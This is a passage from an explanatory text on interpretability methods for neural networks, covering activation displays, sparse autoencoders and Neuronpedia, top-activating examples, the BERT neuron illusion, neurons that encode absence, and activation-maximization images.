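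She may be right, but the row is weak evidence. It averages several kinds of question, so it would look blurred even if the network separated them perfectly. If half of the questions activated a neuron at 10 and the other half at 0, the row would show 5, which no question produced. She learns more when she adds two correctly sorted questions and two misclassified ones as separate rows and finds that their activations are very different.

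Summit, a system by Hohman and colleagues, summarizes whole classes of photographs. They applied it to 1.2 million ImageNet pictures and to InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. For each photograph, Summit takes the maximum of every channel in a layer and ranks the channels by it. It records channels from the top down until they account for 3% of the sum of all the maxima, so it records fewer channels when the strongest ones stand out more. For each class, Summit then counts the photographs for which each channel was recorded. One unusually large activation could distort an average, but it adds only 1 to the count.

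Summit also estimates which channels feed into which others. A channel's activation map is a sum of contributions from the channels in the previous layer. Summit computes each contribution separately, finds its maximum value, and keeps the five contributions with the highest maximums. It then draws a graph of the most prominent channels and connections for a class. The graph for the tench, a fish, includes a channel that responds to hands holding fish, with input from earlier channels for scales, people and fish.

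Hohman and colleagues write that the "tench" prediction depends on this channel. Their numbers show only that the channel is often among the strongest on photographs of tench and has strong connections in the graph. Testing whether the network would still recognize a tench without the channel requires ablation. But the graph does suggest showing the network a tench with nobody holding it, a test that few people would have thought of.

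### From pixels to tokens

The warnings about scale also apply to colored text that shows a language model's activations. If a program sets the color scale by the highest activation in the sentence, some token will always have the strongest color, even if the unit responds only weakly.

Each layer of a typical language model adds its results to a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Researchers record either this list or what one component of the layer adds to it. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the list contains 4,096 numbers, so recording it after each of the model's 36 layers for a 20-token sentence produces almost three million activations from the residual stream alone.

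One input produces too many activations for a person to read, and many of the neurons are polysemantic. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes. The hypothesis holds that a network represents far more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, so that one neuron helps represent many concepts.

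Suppose a layer with only two neurons has to represent three concepts. A text about cats gives the activations (1, 0), a text about ships gives (0, 1), and a text about music gives (1, 1). The first neuron responds to cats and music and the second to ships and music, so both are polysemantic. The two activations together still identify the concept if the text contains only one. But a text about a cat on a ship gives (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), the same as music. The scheme works only if most concepts are absent from most texts, so that such ambiguities are rare.

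### Replacing neurons with sparse features

The second model that identifies sparse features is usually a sparse autoencoder. It trains on the activations of the original network, whose weights stay fixed, and tries to recover the separate concepts from them. Let x be the list of n activations at one token. The encoder turns it into a longer list f of m numbers:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the original list from f:

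x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights and b_enc and b_dec are lists of biases. Each number in f is the activation of one sparse feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction of that feature in the original layer. Training adjusts the weights and biases to make this loss as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the original and reconstructed activations. The term ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations, so it penalizes the autoencoder for using many features or large activations. A larger constant λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

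For the layer with two neurons, these three features work well:

cat = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ship = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

music = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The cat, ship and music features have decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the decoder's biases are zero. On (1, 0) only the cat feature is active, on (0, 1) only the ship feature, and on (1, 1) only the music feature. In each case the activation is 1 and the reconstruction is exact. But a text about a cat on a ship also gives (1, 1), so a display of these features would show "music". Features can therefore give a perfect reconstruction without matching what is in the text.

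Newer sparse autoencoders control sparsity in other ways. A TopK autoencoder sets all but the k largest feature activations to zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero, and its loss penalizes the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team released TopK autoencoders for seven of its models. Those for Qwen3-8B have about 64,000 features per layer, of which at most 50 or 100 are active at any token. Someone examining one token at one layer therefore has at most 50 or 100 numbers to read instead of 4,096.

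The shorter list helps only if the features are easier to understand than neurons. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) credits early work by Cunningham and colleagues with showing that they are. But a comparison like this also needs a control, such as a sparse autoencoder trained on a network with random weights.

### What a public viewer shows

Neuronpedia, an open-source website created by Johnny Lin, lets anyone inspect sparse features without running a model. By October 2026 it covered recent open models such as Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and users could search 50 million features and similar directions. Google DeepMind (2025) released its Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders with an interactive demonstration on the site.

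A user can enter a text, and the site will run it through a model and list the features that respond most. This list is the counterpart of the toolbox's grid. A user can also start with a feature and open its page. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, the page shows the feature's top examples, some statistics, the neurons whose activations correlate with it, and often a label written by a language model. The page also lists positive and negative logits, which indicate the next tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. The user can then type in a text and see where the feature responds.

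These parts of a page don't always agree. On Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini labeled one feature "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities". The feature is active on 0.041% of tokens. If that figure refers to the page's 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, it comes to about 1,300 of 3.1 million tokens. The next tokens the feature promotes most are "typical", "example" and "sample", along with the word for "example" in other languages, which the label gives no reason to expect. A user could test the feature on one sentence that gives an example of something other than a user interface, and another that describes a user interface without giving an example.

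The Qwen team used a list of this kind to debug a model that switched to Chinese partway through its response to an English prompt. They ranked the features by activation on the response and found a strongly active one for Chinese. This alone doesn't show that the feature caused the switch, because a feature for Chinese would be active on Chinese text either way. When the team suppressed the feature, the Chinese text disappeared, which is better evidence that it caused the switch.

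### What sparse features leave out

A list of sparse features describes the reconstruction x̂, not the activations x. The difference, x − x̂, has no label and normally doesn't appear on the screen. In the layer with two neurons, suppose the activations are (0.6, 0.2). The cat feature is then 0.4, the other two are 0, and the reconstruction is (0.4, 0). The display shows only a weak response to cats. The missing part, (0.2, 0.2), points exactly in the music direction but is too small to activate the music feature. Neuronpedia's description of its feature pages does not mention any measure of this error.

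Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the error is far from random in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, which makes it harder to ignore. A linear function of the original activations could predict about half of it, from 15% to 72% depending on the autoencoder. This suggests that sparse autoencoders systematically miss whole groups of directions. Larger autoencoders make smaller errors, but the tokens they reconstruct worst are mostly the same as for smaller ones. With the number of active features per token fixed, the part of the error that the linear function could not predict stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the autoencoders grew. Adding more features may therefore never remove that part.

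Developers usually report the size of the error as "variance explained", which is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for an autoencoder that always outputs the average activations. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this score can be misleading. Their autoencoders for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the variance, but massive activations place nearly 99.9% of that variance along a single direction, which the autoencoders reproduce almost perfectly. They miss 33% of the remaining variance, but because that remainder is only about 0.11% of the total, the loss lowers the score by only about 0.04 percentage points.

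A person reading the display cares about that small remainder. Massive activations can be nearly the same whatever the text, so the reader can learn little from them about any particular sentence. Across the models that Delisle and Tan examined this way, standard autoencoders left between 12% and 33% of the remaining variance unexplained.

Delisle and Tan also trained autoencoders repeatedly on the same activations, changing only the random starting weights, and ranked the features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another run. Two websites could therefore display different "most important features" for the same model and sentence, even if both reported excellent reconstruction scores. In the two Gemma 2 models they tested, however, where a single direction dominates less, around nine in ten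 of the top features recurred. In the models where most top features did not recur, removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share that did from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

Some tokens can also have activations unlike those the autoencoder was trained on. To keep training stable, the Qwen team excluded inputs with extremely large ("massive") activations, which in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B occurred mostly at the first token of a text. The features displayed for that token therefore probably come from an autoencoder working outside its training range.

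Researchers can also measure the error by replacing x with x̂ inside the model and checking how much worse it predicts the next token. This measure doesn't always agree with variance explained. When He and colleagues allowed more features to be active at each token, variance explained hardly changed, but the model's predictions generally improved. An error that looks negligible in the activations can therefore still affect the model's predictions. McDougall and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality.

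A program that displays sparse features could print the size of x − x̂ next to each token, since it already has both x and x̂. This would at least show readers the tokens where the list of features is seriously incomplete.

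## Finding the inputs that excite a unit most

The activations on one input show which units responded, but not what else would make them respond. A channel that responds to a photograph of a dog may respond to dogs, to fur or to the grass behind the dog. To narrow this down, a person can look at the channel's top examples, which are the inputs in a dataset that it responded to most strongly. Each example is displayed with a mark showing where the channel responded.

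### From a dataset to a page of examples

A channel has an activation at every position, so the program has to rank the photographs by a summary such as the average or the maximum. The maximum favors strong, localized responses. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) warns that photographs chosen this way can be harder to interpret, because only a small region of each may show what the channel responds to. Marking that region or cropping the photograph to it reduces this problem.

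For text, the usual display is a list of snippets. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a system that describes sparse features in words, takes its examples from Neuronpedia, removes duplicates and keeps up to 12 per feature. Each snippet extends at most 18 tokens on either side of the token with the highest activation. The system marks that token and every stretch where the activation is at least 60% of the snippet's maximum.

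A fixed window may cut off the words that caused the response or include many irrelevant ones. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, instead used the neuron's activation to decide where to cut. They ran 10,000 texts through GPT-2, kept the 20 with the highest activation for each neuron, and removed words from the beginning of each text for as long as the activation stayed at 80% or more of its original value. For a neuron that helps the model predict the word "go", this reduced a news article about a new ballpark to "while baseball stadiums can come and", a phrase that "go" would naturally complete.

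Most people seem to need fewer than twenty examples, and the number matters much less than where the examples come from. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), earlier work suggests that going beyond 5 or 10 top examples improves descriptions very little. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 explain the components that activate these neurons using 10, 20 and 30 texts, and the explanations scored 0.571, 0.575 and 0.565, respectively. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

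The dataset limits what anyone can find. A unit that responds to Welsh, for example, has no Welsh top examples in a collection of English novels. Searching a large dataset also takes a lot of computation, even for someone who cares about only a few units. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, tested a shortcut for sparse features that inserts every token in the model's vocabulary into a very short template, such as "The" followed by the token. They scored the resulting descriptions on whether matching texts activated the feature and near misses did not. Descriptions that started from these short inputs scored 88.5% after refinement, compared with 91.4% for those that started from Neuronpedia's examples. The shortcut works best when a single word is enough to activate the feature.

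### A dog detector that mostly detects other things

In an invented example, a dataset contains 10,000 photographs, and 1,000 of them show dogs. A unit's activation exceeds some threshold (the unit "fires") on 500 photographs, and 200 of those show dogs. The 20 photographs with the highest activations all show dogs, so a person who looks at them calls the unit a dog detector.

| Question | Count | Share |
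|---|---|---|
| How many of the top 20 examples show dogs? | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| How many of the photographs on which the unit fires show dogs? | 200 of 500 | 40% |
| On how many of the dog photographs does the unit fire? | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |

The label has some basis. The unit fires on 20% of the dogs but only about 3% of the other photographs (300 of 9,000), so it is six times as likely to fire when there is a dog. But anyone who relied on it to find dogs would miss 800 of them, and 300 of the 500 photographs it fires on have no dog.

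Collecting more top examples might not reveal this, since even the top 200 could all be dogs. Twenty photographs drawn at random from the 500 would include about eight dogs on average, and the chance that all 20 were dogs would be less than one in 90 million. The shares also depend on the threshold. If only the top 20 photographs passed it, 100% of the firings would be on dogs, but the unit would fire on only 2% of the dogs.

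The dog-face channel of Yosinski and colleagues, which also responded to flowers on a blanket, is a real case of the same kind. They used the deconvolutional method to project the channel's nine top examples back onto their pixels, and those pictures contained no flowers either. A more detailed analysis of the same nine photographs could not have corrected the mistake, because someone had to show the network a blanket with flowers. That one picture is enough to show that "dog faces" is incomplete, but not to estimate how often the channel responds to something else, so we can't use it to fill in the 40% and the 20% for this channel.

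### Sampling below the top

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduced an automatic method for labeling neurons in image networks, shows random pictures from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% by activation for some of the most interpretable neurons in two networks. The labels fit the top 0.1% quite well, but many of the pictures from the top 1% and 5% were only slightly related to the label. Labels for simple properties such as colors fit these pictures better than labels for more abstract ones. In a dataset of 10,000 pictures, the top 0.1% is ten pictures, about as many as people normally look at when inspecting a neuron.

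Examples with medium activations can also reveal a problem that the top examples don't. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) examines output neurons, whose activations determine the predicted class. It opens with a model that has learned a known bias, which is visible in the examples with medium activations but not in the top ones. A plausible reason is that the strongest examples of a class contain both the object and its usual background, while a picture with a medium activation may contain only one of the two.

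It also helps to see inputs that activate the unit only weakly. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, the top examples for a sparse feature and asked which of two new pictures would activate it more. The two pictures had similar overall representations in the network but differed sharply on that feature. With top examples alone, the model was right 61% to 75% of the time, depending on the dataset and the network, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding pictures with low activations raised its accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points on datasets of birds and cars, and by about 2 points on ImageNet.

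Features that respond to birds and cars are harder to interpret because so many properties of birds and cars occur together. One feature was active on birds with pale tail feathers, but the top and bottom examples could not rule out that it responded to the tail's pose or prominence, or to birds in flight. More examples don't help much if almost every bird that shows a pale tail is also flying.

How to sample depends on what you want to know. Most activations are zero or close to it, so examples spaced evenly by rank nearly all come from inputs that barely activate the unit. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) reported this problem and found it more informative to space its 32 points evenly between the lowest and highest activations. This shows how the inputs change as the activation rises. However, it samples rare and common activation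 levels equally, so it can't show how often each occurs. A random sample of the inputs that activate the unit is better for that.

Sampling below the top activations also offers some protection against deception. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) explains how someone could build a network in which a unit's top photographs are unrelated to what it normally responds to. The trick can leave activations outside, say, the top 5% unchanged, so a person who also looked at weaker responses might notice it.

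### Neuron 221

The best-known warning about top examples concerns BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018. Its final layer produces 768 numbers at a special token at the start of the text, and people often use them to summarize the sentence. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) treated each number as a neuron's activation and looked for the sentences that made it largest.

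One study used four datasets: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 sentences from across Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. On the Quora questions, the top examples for neuron 221 included several about the meaning of a song, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel", so the neuron appeared to respond to song titles. On the question-answering dataset, the top examples included sentences that began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in September 1940. On the novels, they included sentences about people pulling a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Each list on its own suggests a clear label for the neuron, but the labels are unrelated.

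To find out whether this was typical, the researchers examined sets of ten sentences for a shared pattern, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (a random weighted combination of all 768 neurons), or ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which dataset it came from but not whether the sentences were top examples or random ones.

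| | Neurons | Random directions | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets judged | 25 | 33 | 29 |
| Both annotators found a pattern | 80% | 82% | 14% |
| Only one annotator found a pattern | 8% | 18% | 38% |
| Average number of sentences that fit the pattern | 6.8 | 6.9 | 5.1 |

The top examples clearly had something in common that random sentences lacked. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. That average seems to be based on few neurons. The breakdown by dataset adds up to 25 sets, only five of them from Quora, so the annotators could have judged at most five neurons on all four datasets.

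The result for random directions is arguably more damaging, because nobody would expect an arbitrary mixture of 768 neurons to stand for a concept, yet its top examples looked just as meaningful as a single neuron's. So for BERT's final layer, coherent top examples are not evidence that a unit means anything in particular.

### Why the same neuron looked different

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion by how BERT arranges sentences in space. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. A neuron's activation measures how far a sentence lies in one particular direction.

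The researchers distinguish three kinds of concept. A global concept becomes more common as a unit's activation rises, in any dataset. A dataset-level concept does so in one dataset but not in others. A local concept is shared by a cluster of nearby inputs, such as sentences about mathematics, but there is no direction in activation space along which inputs become steadily more mathematical. The ten inputs that excite a unit most may well come from the same cluster. A person who looks at them will notice mathematics and conclude that the unit represents mathematics, when the cluster just happens to contain the dataset's highest activations for that unit.

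A simple classifier could tell from the 768 numbers, with high accuracy, which dataset a sentence came from, so the datasets occupy separate regions. To look for global concepts, the researchers took 915 tokens that were common in all four datasets. For each neuron, they divided the sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a token became steadily more frequent or steadily less frequent from the lowest group to the highest. Chance would produce this for 2/5!, or 1.7%, of the pairs of neuron and token. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce across four datasets, so some global concepts exist. They mostly involve very common words such as "can" and "is", which a person reading ten sentences would hardly notice.

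The evidence for local concepts is weaker. The researchers measured whether a neuron's top examples were as close to one another as each was to its nearest neighbors in the whole dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.026 for sets in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for sets in which they had not. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but both averages are so low that they give little support to the researchers' conclusion that local clusters are the main source of the patterns.

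They also found that unusual sentences recur among the top examples. The most isolated 1% of the Quora questions made up 48% of the neurons' top-ten examples, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 different neurons. However, removing these outliers did not remove the illusion. Some patterns may also have depended on who was looking, since one annotator reported 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

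*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the conflicting patterns to subtle polysemanticity instead. If so, neuron 221 might respond to song titles, dates and objects in pockets, whereas on the map reading it might respond to none of them. Top examples can't show which explanation is right, but edited sentences could help. If adding a date to many different sentences reliably raised the activation, the neuron would be responding to dates.

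### Do broader datasets solve the problem?

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Neo and colleagues argue that their work may avoid the illusion because they drew their texts from The Pile, a large collection that combines code, books, academic papers and other sources. All 50 sets of top examples they looked at contained texts from at least two of these sources, and 46 contained texts from at least three. A pattern shared by top examples from a programming forum, a novel and a medical paper is unlikely to be a quirk of one source. Their neurons were also a favorable choice, because each has output weights that closely match one token, which gives it a clear role regardless of its top examples.

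But a mixed dataset can also hide the problem. Suppose a neuron reaches 9 on questions about songs and never more than 6 on sentences with dates. If the two kinds of text are ranked together, the questions about songs could fill the top 20 and leave out the sentences with dates, while separate rankings would show both. This is a realistic worry for BERT. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of datasets, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all ten sentences from one dataset would have outranked all ten from the other. Ranking each source separately and comparing the lists is therefore safer. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text, and that they looked only at the top of the range.

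Even a very broad dataset may leave much of a unit's activation range unexplored. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) tried every entry in BERT's vocabulary on 924 neurons. On average, the best single word for a neuron produced an activation of 1.3, while an input synthesized for that neuron produced 42.5. They doubt that a word that reaches 3% of a neuron's potential can faithfully describe what the neuron encodes. But the synthesized inputs did not resemble any real word, so BERT may never come near such activations in ordinary use. Full sentences might also produce higher activations than single words do.

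### Units that respond to what is missing

Top examples also show only what is in them, so they can't show that a unit's activation rises when something is absent. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies such units. It defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation.

A network can build such a neuron by combining a negative weight on a unit that detects the concept with something else that pushes the activation up. For example, a hypothetical neuron might compute ReLU(s − 2p), where s measures how much a picture looks like an Irish setter and p measures how much it looks like a Sussex spaniel, a similar breed.

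| Photograph | s | p | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Spaniel | 1 | 3 | −5 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top examples are all setters. Spaniels are missing, but so are cars and bridges, so nobody would guess from these examples that spaniels matter. The lowest activations after ReLU don't help either, because the spaniel and the car both give 0. The spaniel stands out only in the values before ReLU.

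Hesse and colleagues therefore search for the image patches that give a unit its lowest value before the activation function. They also use saliency maps that keep positive and negative signs. Such maps usually explain a class score on pictures of that class, where concepts that lower the score rarely appear. The researchers therefore also compute the map for the "setter" score on pictures of other classes, so that a spaniel's snout can show up as a negative region.

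They then tested channels in the last layer before the classifier in three image networks. For each channel, they took its top 100 examples, pasted a small square patch into a random corner of each, and measured the activation again. The table gives averages over all the channels.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
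| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The least activating patches had a significantly different effect from random ones in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. These shares are less dramatic than they sound, because the researchers searched the whole dataset for the most suppressive patches and compared them with random ones. In VGG19 and ResNet-50, the activation is also an average over positions, so pasting in a patch with a very low value almost automatically lowers it. The result shows that nearly every channel has something that suppresses it, and that top examples would not reveal what it is. It doesn't measure how often the suppression matters in ordinary photographs.

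Some examples suggest that this suppression has a purpose. One ResNet-50 channel important for recognizing Border collies responds to parts of Border collies and is suppressed by parts of Leonbergers, another long-haired breed. Hesse and colleagues saw this pattern in several channels and suggest that absences help the network distinguish similar classes. For each channel, they hand-picked three clear patches from the eight that activated it least, but the full sets for two of these channels were more varied.

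Some units in language models also have informative lowest activations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron whose highest activations, between 3.5 and 3.9, occur on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced". Its average activation is −2.0, and its lowest, between −7.2 and −6.4, occur mostly on "is" and "are". These values are measured before the activation function, a smooth version of ReLU that maps both −2 and −7 to nearly zero. Later layers therefore receive nearly the same signal for "is" as for an average word, and the strong negative response matters mainly because it keeps the neuron from firing.

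An attempt to correct a network can fail if it ignores what the network infers from a missing feature. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colorful patch next to it and no malignant one did, so the network learned to look for the patch. A standard correction penalizes the network for relying on the patch when it predicts "benign". After this correction, the network correctly classified only 17% of malignant lesions that had a patch beside them, because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer. When the researchers also penalized the patch's influence on the "malignant" score, this rose to 43%, which is still below the 50% expected from random guessing. On photographs without patches, the network's average accuracy was 81%, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data, and the researchers consider it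 largely corrected.

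## Synthesizing an input that excites a unit

Searching a dataset for top examples can only find inputs it already contains. Feature visualization, also called activation maximization, synthesizes a new input instead. *Feature Visualization* recommends the method because it separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause. If a unit responds to birds and not to branches, adding a branch to the image does not increase the unit's activation.

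The images are often striking, but they depend heavily on the choices of whoever runs the program. There is also good evidence that some of them excite a network differently than photographs do.

### Following the gradient

Training adjusts a network's weights to suit its inputs. Activation maximization leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input:

1. Choose a unit and start from an image of random noise.
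2. Run the image through the network and record the unit's activation.
3. Work backward through the network to compute the gradient, which lists the derivative of the activation with respect to every number in the image.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
5. Regularize the image, meaning push it slightly toward something a person can make sense of, for example by blurring it.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the activation is high enough or the program has taken a set number of steps.

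For the toy neuron with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and bias −1, the gradient of the total before ReLU is the list of weights. Suppose the program starts at (0.2, 0.1, −0.2), where the total is −0.8, and adds 0.1 times the gradient at each step. The input moves to (0.4, 0, −0.15) and then to (0.6, −0.1, −0.1), while the total rises to −0.275 and then to 0.25. If the program had used the gradient of the activation after ReLU instead, the input would not have moved, because ReLU turns every total near −0.8 into zero and so the gradient there is zero.

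Each further step adds 0.525 to the total, and without regularization this never ends. Yosinski and colleagues therefore state the goal as finding the image

x* = argmax (aᵢ(x) − R_θ(x)),

where aᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i on image x, and R_θ(x) is a penalty for images with unwanted properties. The settings θ determine how severe the penalty is. In practice they use a slightly different rule, which they apply at every step:

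x ← r_θ(x + η · ∂aᵢ/∂x)

Here η is the step size, ∂aᵢ/∂x is the gradient, and r_θ is an operation that makes the image slightly more regular. This form is more flexible because r_θ can be any operation, even one that doesn't correspond to a penalty. If r_θ multiplies the toy neuron's input by 0.9 after each step, the input settles at (1.8, −0.9, 0.45), which is 0.9 times the weights, and the total stops at 3.725.

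In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the program has to recompute it at every step. The program can also get stuck at an image that no small change improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere. Synthesized images usually produce much higher activations than photographs, but *Don't trust your eyes* reports that for some units in a network trained to resist deceptive inputs, a photograph produced a slightly higher activation than the synthesized image. The method therefore doesn't always find the input that excites the unit most.

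### Why unregularized images look like noise

Without step 5, the program tends to produce what Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) call a "rubbish example", an image that looks like nothing in particular but strongly excites the unit. According to Yosinski and colleagues, these images typically contain extreme pixel values, fine repetitive patterns, and copies of common motifs with no overall structure.

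Part of the reason is the number of pixels. The images in their study are 227 pixels wide and high with three color values per pixel, or 154,587 numbers. Suppose the derivative of the activation with respect to each number is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every number by 0.1 in the favorable direction then raises the activation by about 155, as long as the gradient stays roughly constant. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, nobody could see a change of 0.1. The favorable direction can also differ from one pixel to the next, so after many such steps the image looks like static on an old television.

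Yosinski and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for why fine patterns are more prominent than broad ones in synthesized images. In the first layer, some filters detect broad, gradual changes in brightness and others detect fine stripes. On ordinary photographs, the five filters for the broadest patterns had an average activation of 90, and the five for the finest patterns averaged 5.4. To influence a unit in the next layer about equally, the fine filters would need weights about 17 times as large. A small change in a fine filter's activation would then move the unit 17 times as much as the same change in a broad filter's. Since the gradient passes back through these weights, it would favor fine detail. Yosinski and colleagues measured the activations but assumed the larger weights.

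### Four regularizers and what they prevent

Yosinski and colleagues tried four regularizers, each aimed at a different defect.

| Regularizer | What the program does | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| L2 decay | Multiplies every number in the image by slightly less than 1 | A few extreme pixels that dominate the image |
| Gaussian blur | Mixes each pixel with its neighbors | Fine, noise-like patterns |
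| Clipping pixels with small norm | Sets the pixels with the smallest values to zero | Faint patterns around the main object |
| Clipping pixels with small contribution | Sets the pixels that matter least to the activation to zero | Patterns that are visible but hardly affect the unit |

Clipping is useful because almost every pixel has some effect on the unit. Even if the middle of the image already shows a convincing dog, gradient ascent keeps changing the corners because those changes slightly increase the activation. A pixel that clipping sets to zero takes on its average color in the training photographs, because this network's input is the image minus that average.

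To measure every pixel's contribution exactly, the program would have to set each pixel to zero in turn and run the network again, which means 51,529 runs per step. Yosinski and colleagues instead estimate a pixel's contribution by multiplying each of its three numbers by the corresponding derivative, adding the products and taking the absolute value. This needs only the gradient, which the program has already computed.

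Too much regularization can make the optimization fail or make the images harder to interpret. The researchers therefore tried 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the resulting images and kept four of the combinations. The one they liked best multiplies the image by 0.9999 at each step, blurs it slightly every fourth step and uses neither kind of clipping. It produced most of the images in their paper.

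For the "gorilla" output unit, the four combinations of regularizers give different pictures. They range from fine detail to smooth shapes, and from images that fill the frame to sparse outlines. The unit is the same each time, so these differences come from the regularizers. Yosinski and colleagues recommend viewing all four versions. A dark face that appears in every version is more likely to reflect the network than a texture that appears in only one.

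They chose the settings by how the images looked, which favors plausibility and doesn't test faithfulness. They report that people can nearly always guess an output unit's class from a set of these images. But for most classes they show four images picked for being interpretable, and they describe no experiment in which someone guessed without knowing the answer.

Starting from different noise also gives different images. In this network, the images for one unit varied more in later layers, with a large jump between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. Yosinski and colleagues take this as a sign that units in later layers respond to the same thing in many forms, such as a face at any angle. Some of the variation could also come from runs that ended at different local optima.

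### How much realism to add

A classifier might learn to recognize jaguars by their spots and ignore their legs, since other animals have legs too. If so, a synthesized image would show a whole jaguar only if the regularizer supplied the legs. Yosinski and colleagues argue that networks learn more than this. Some of their images show beetles with a coherent structure more than 100 pixels across. That structure must have come from the network, because blur and decay contain no information about what a beetle looks like.

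They then suggest regularizers trained on images, which could produce much more realistic results. But this would weaken their argument about the beetles. If a regularizer has learned what animals look like, it can add legs to a jaguar whether or not the classifier responds to legs, and a viewer can't tell which model the legs came from.

Magnitude-constrained optimization (MACO), a more recent method, uses more limited knowledge about photographs. Any image is a sum of waves of brightness, from broad ones that cross the whole image to fine ones only a few pixels wide. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO keeps the magnitudes fixed at values typical of photographs and uses the gradient to change only the phases.

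Suppose a row of pixels consists of a broad wave of magnitude 4 and a fine wave of magnitude 1, and a unit responds to the brightness of one pixel. The program can slide both waves until they peak at that pixel, giving it a brightness of 5. Strengthening the fine wave would make the pixel brighter still, but the program can't do this, so it avoids the usual cause of noise.

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, write that this constraint keeps the image within the range of natural images. That seems too strong, because an image with typical magnitudes and random phases looks like fog. The constraint rules out many unnatural images, but not all.

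Yamauchi and colleagues use MACO to explain individual predictions. When a classifier labels a photograph, their system estimates how much each neuron in a layer contributed to the score of the predicted class and picks the top six. It then synthesizes one image that maximizes the sum of these neurons' activations. Finally, it uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to find the phrases that best fit the synthesized image. For a photograph of a cat with cushions, the system returned "whisker spots", while an earlier method that described the whole photograph returned "cushions".

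To check the synthesized images, Yamauchi and colleagues fed them back to the classifier. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, 92% of the images received the label the classifier had given the original photograph. This is encouraging but not surprising, because the program had built each image to excite the neurons that contributed most to that label.

For a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens, only 11% of the synthesized images received the original label. Using sparse features from a TopK autoencoder instead of neurons raised this to 99%. A second transformer improved from 8% to 89%, while all three convolutional networks did somewhat worse with sparse features. A synthesized image can therefore fail because of the choice of unit, even if the optimization works well.

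### A noise detector and a gray square

Even a perfect optimizer can produce a misleading result. In a 2017 blog post, *Gaussian Distributions are Soap Bubbles*, Huszár imagines a neuron that has learned to detect images of random noise, yet the input that excites it most may be a plain gray square.

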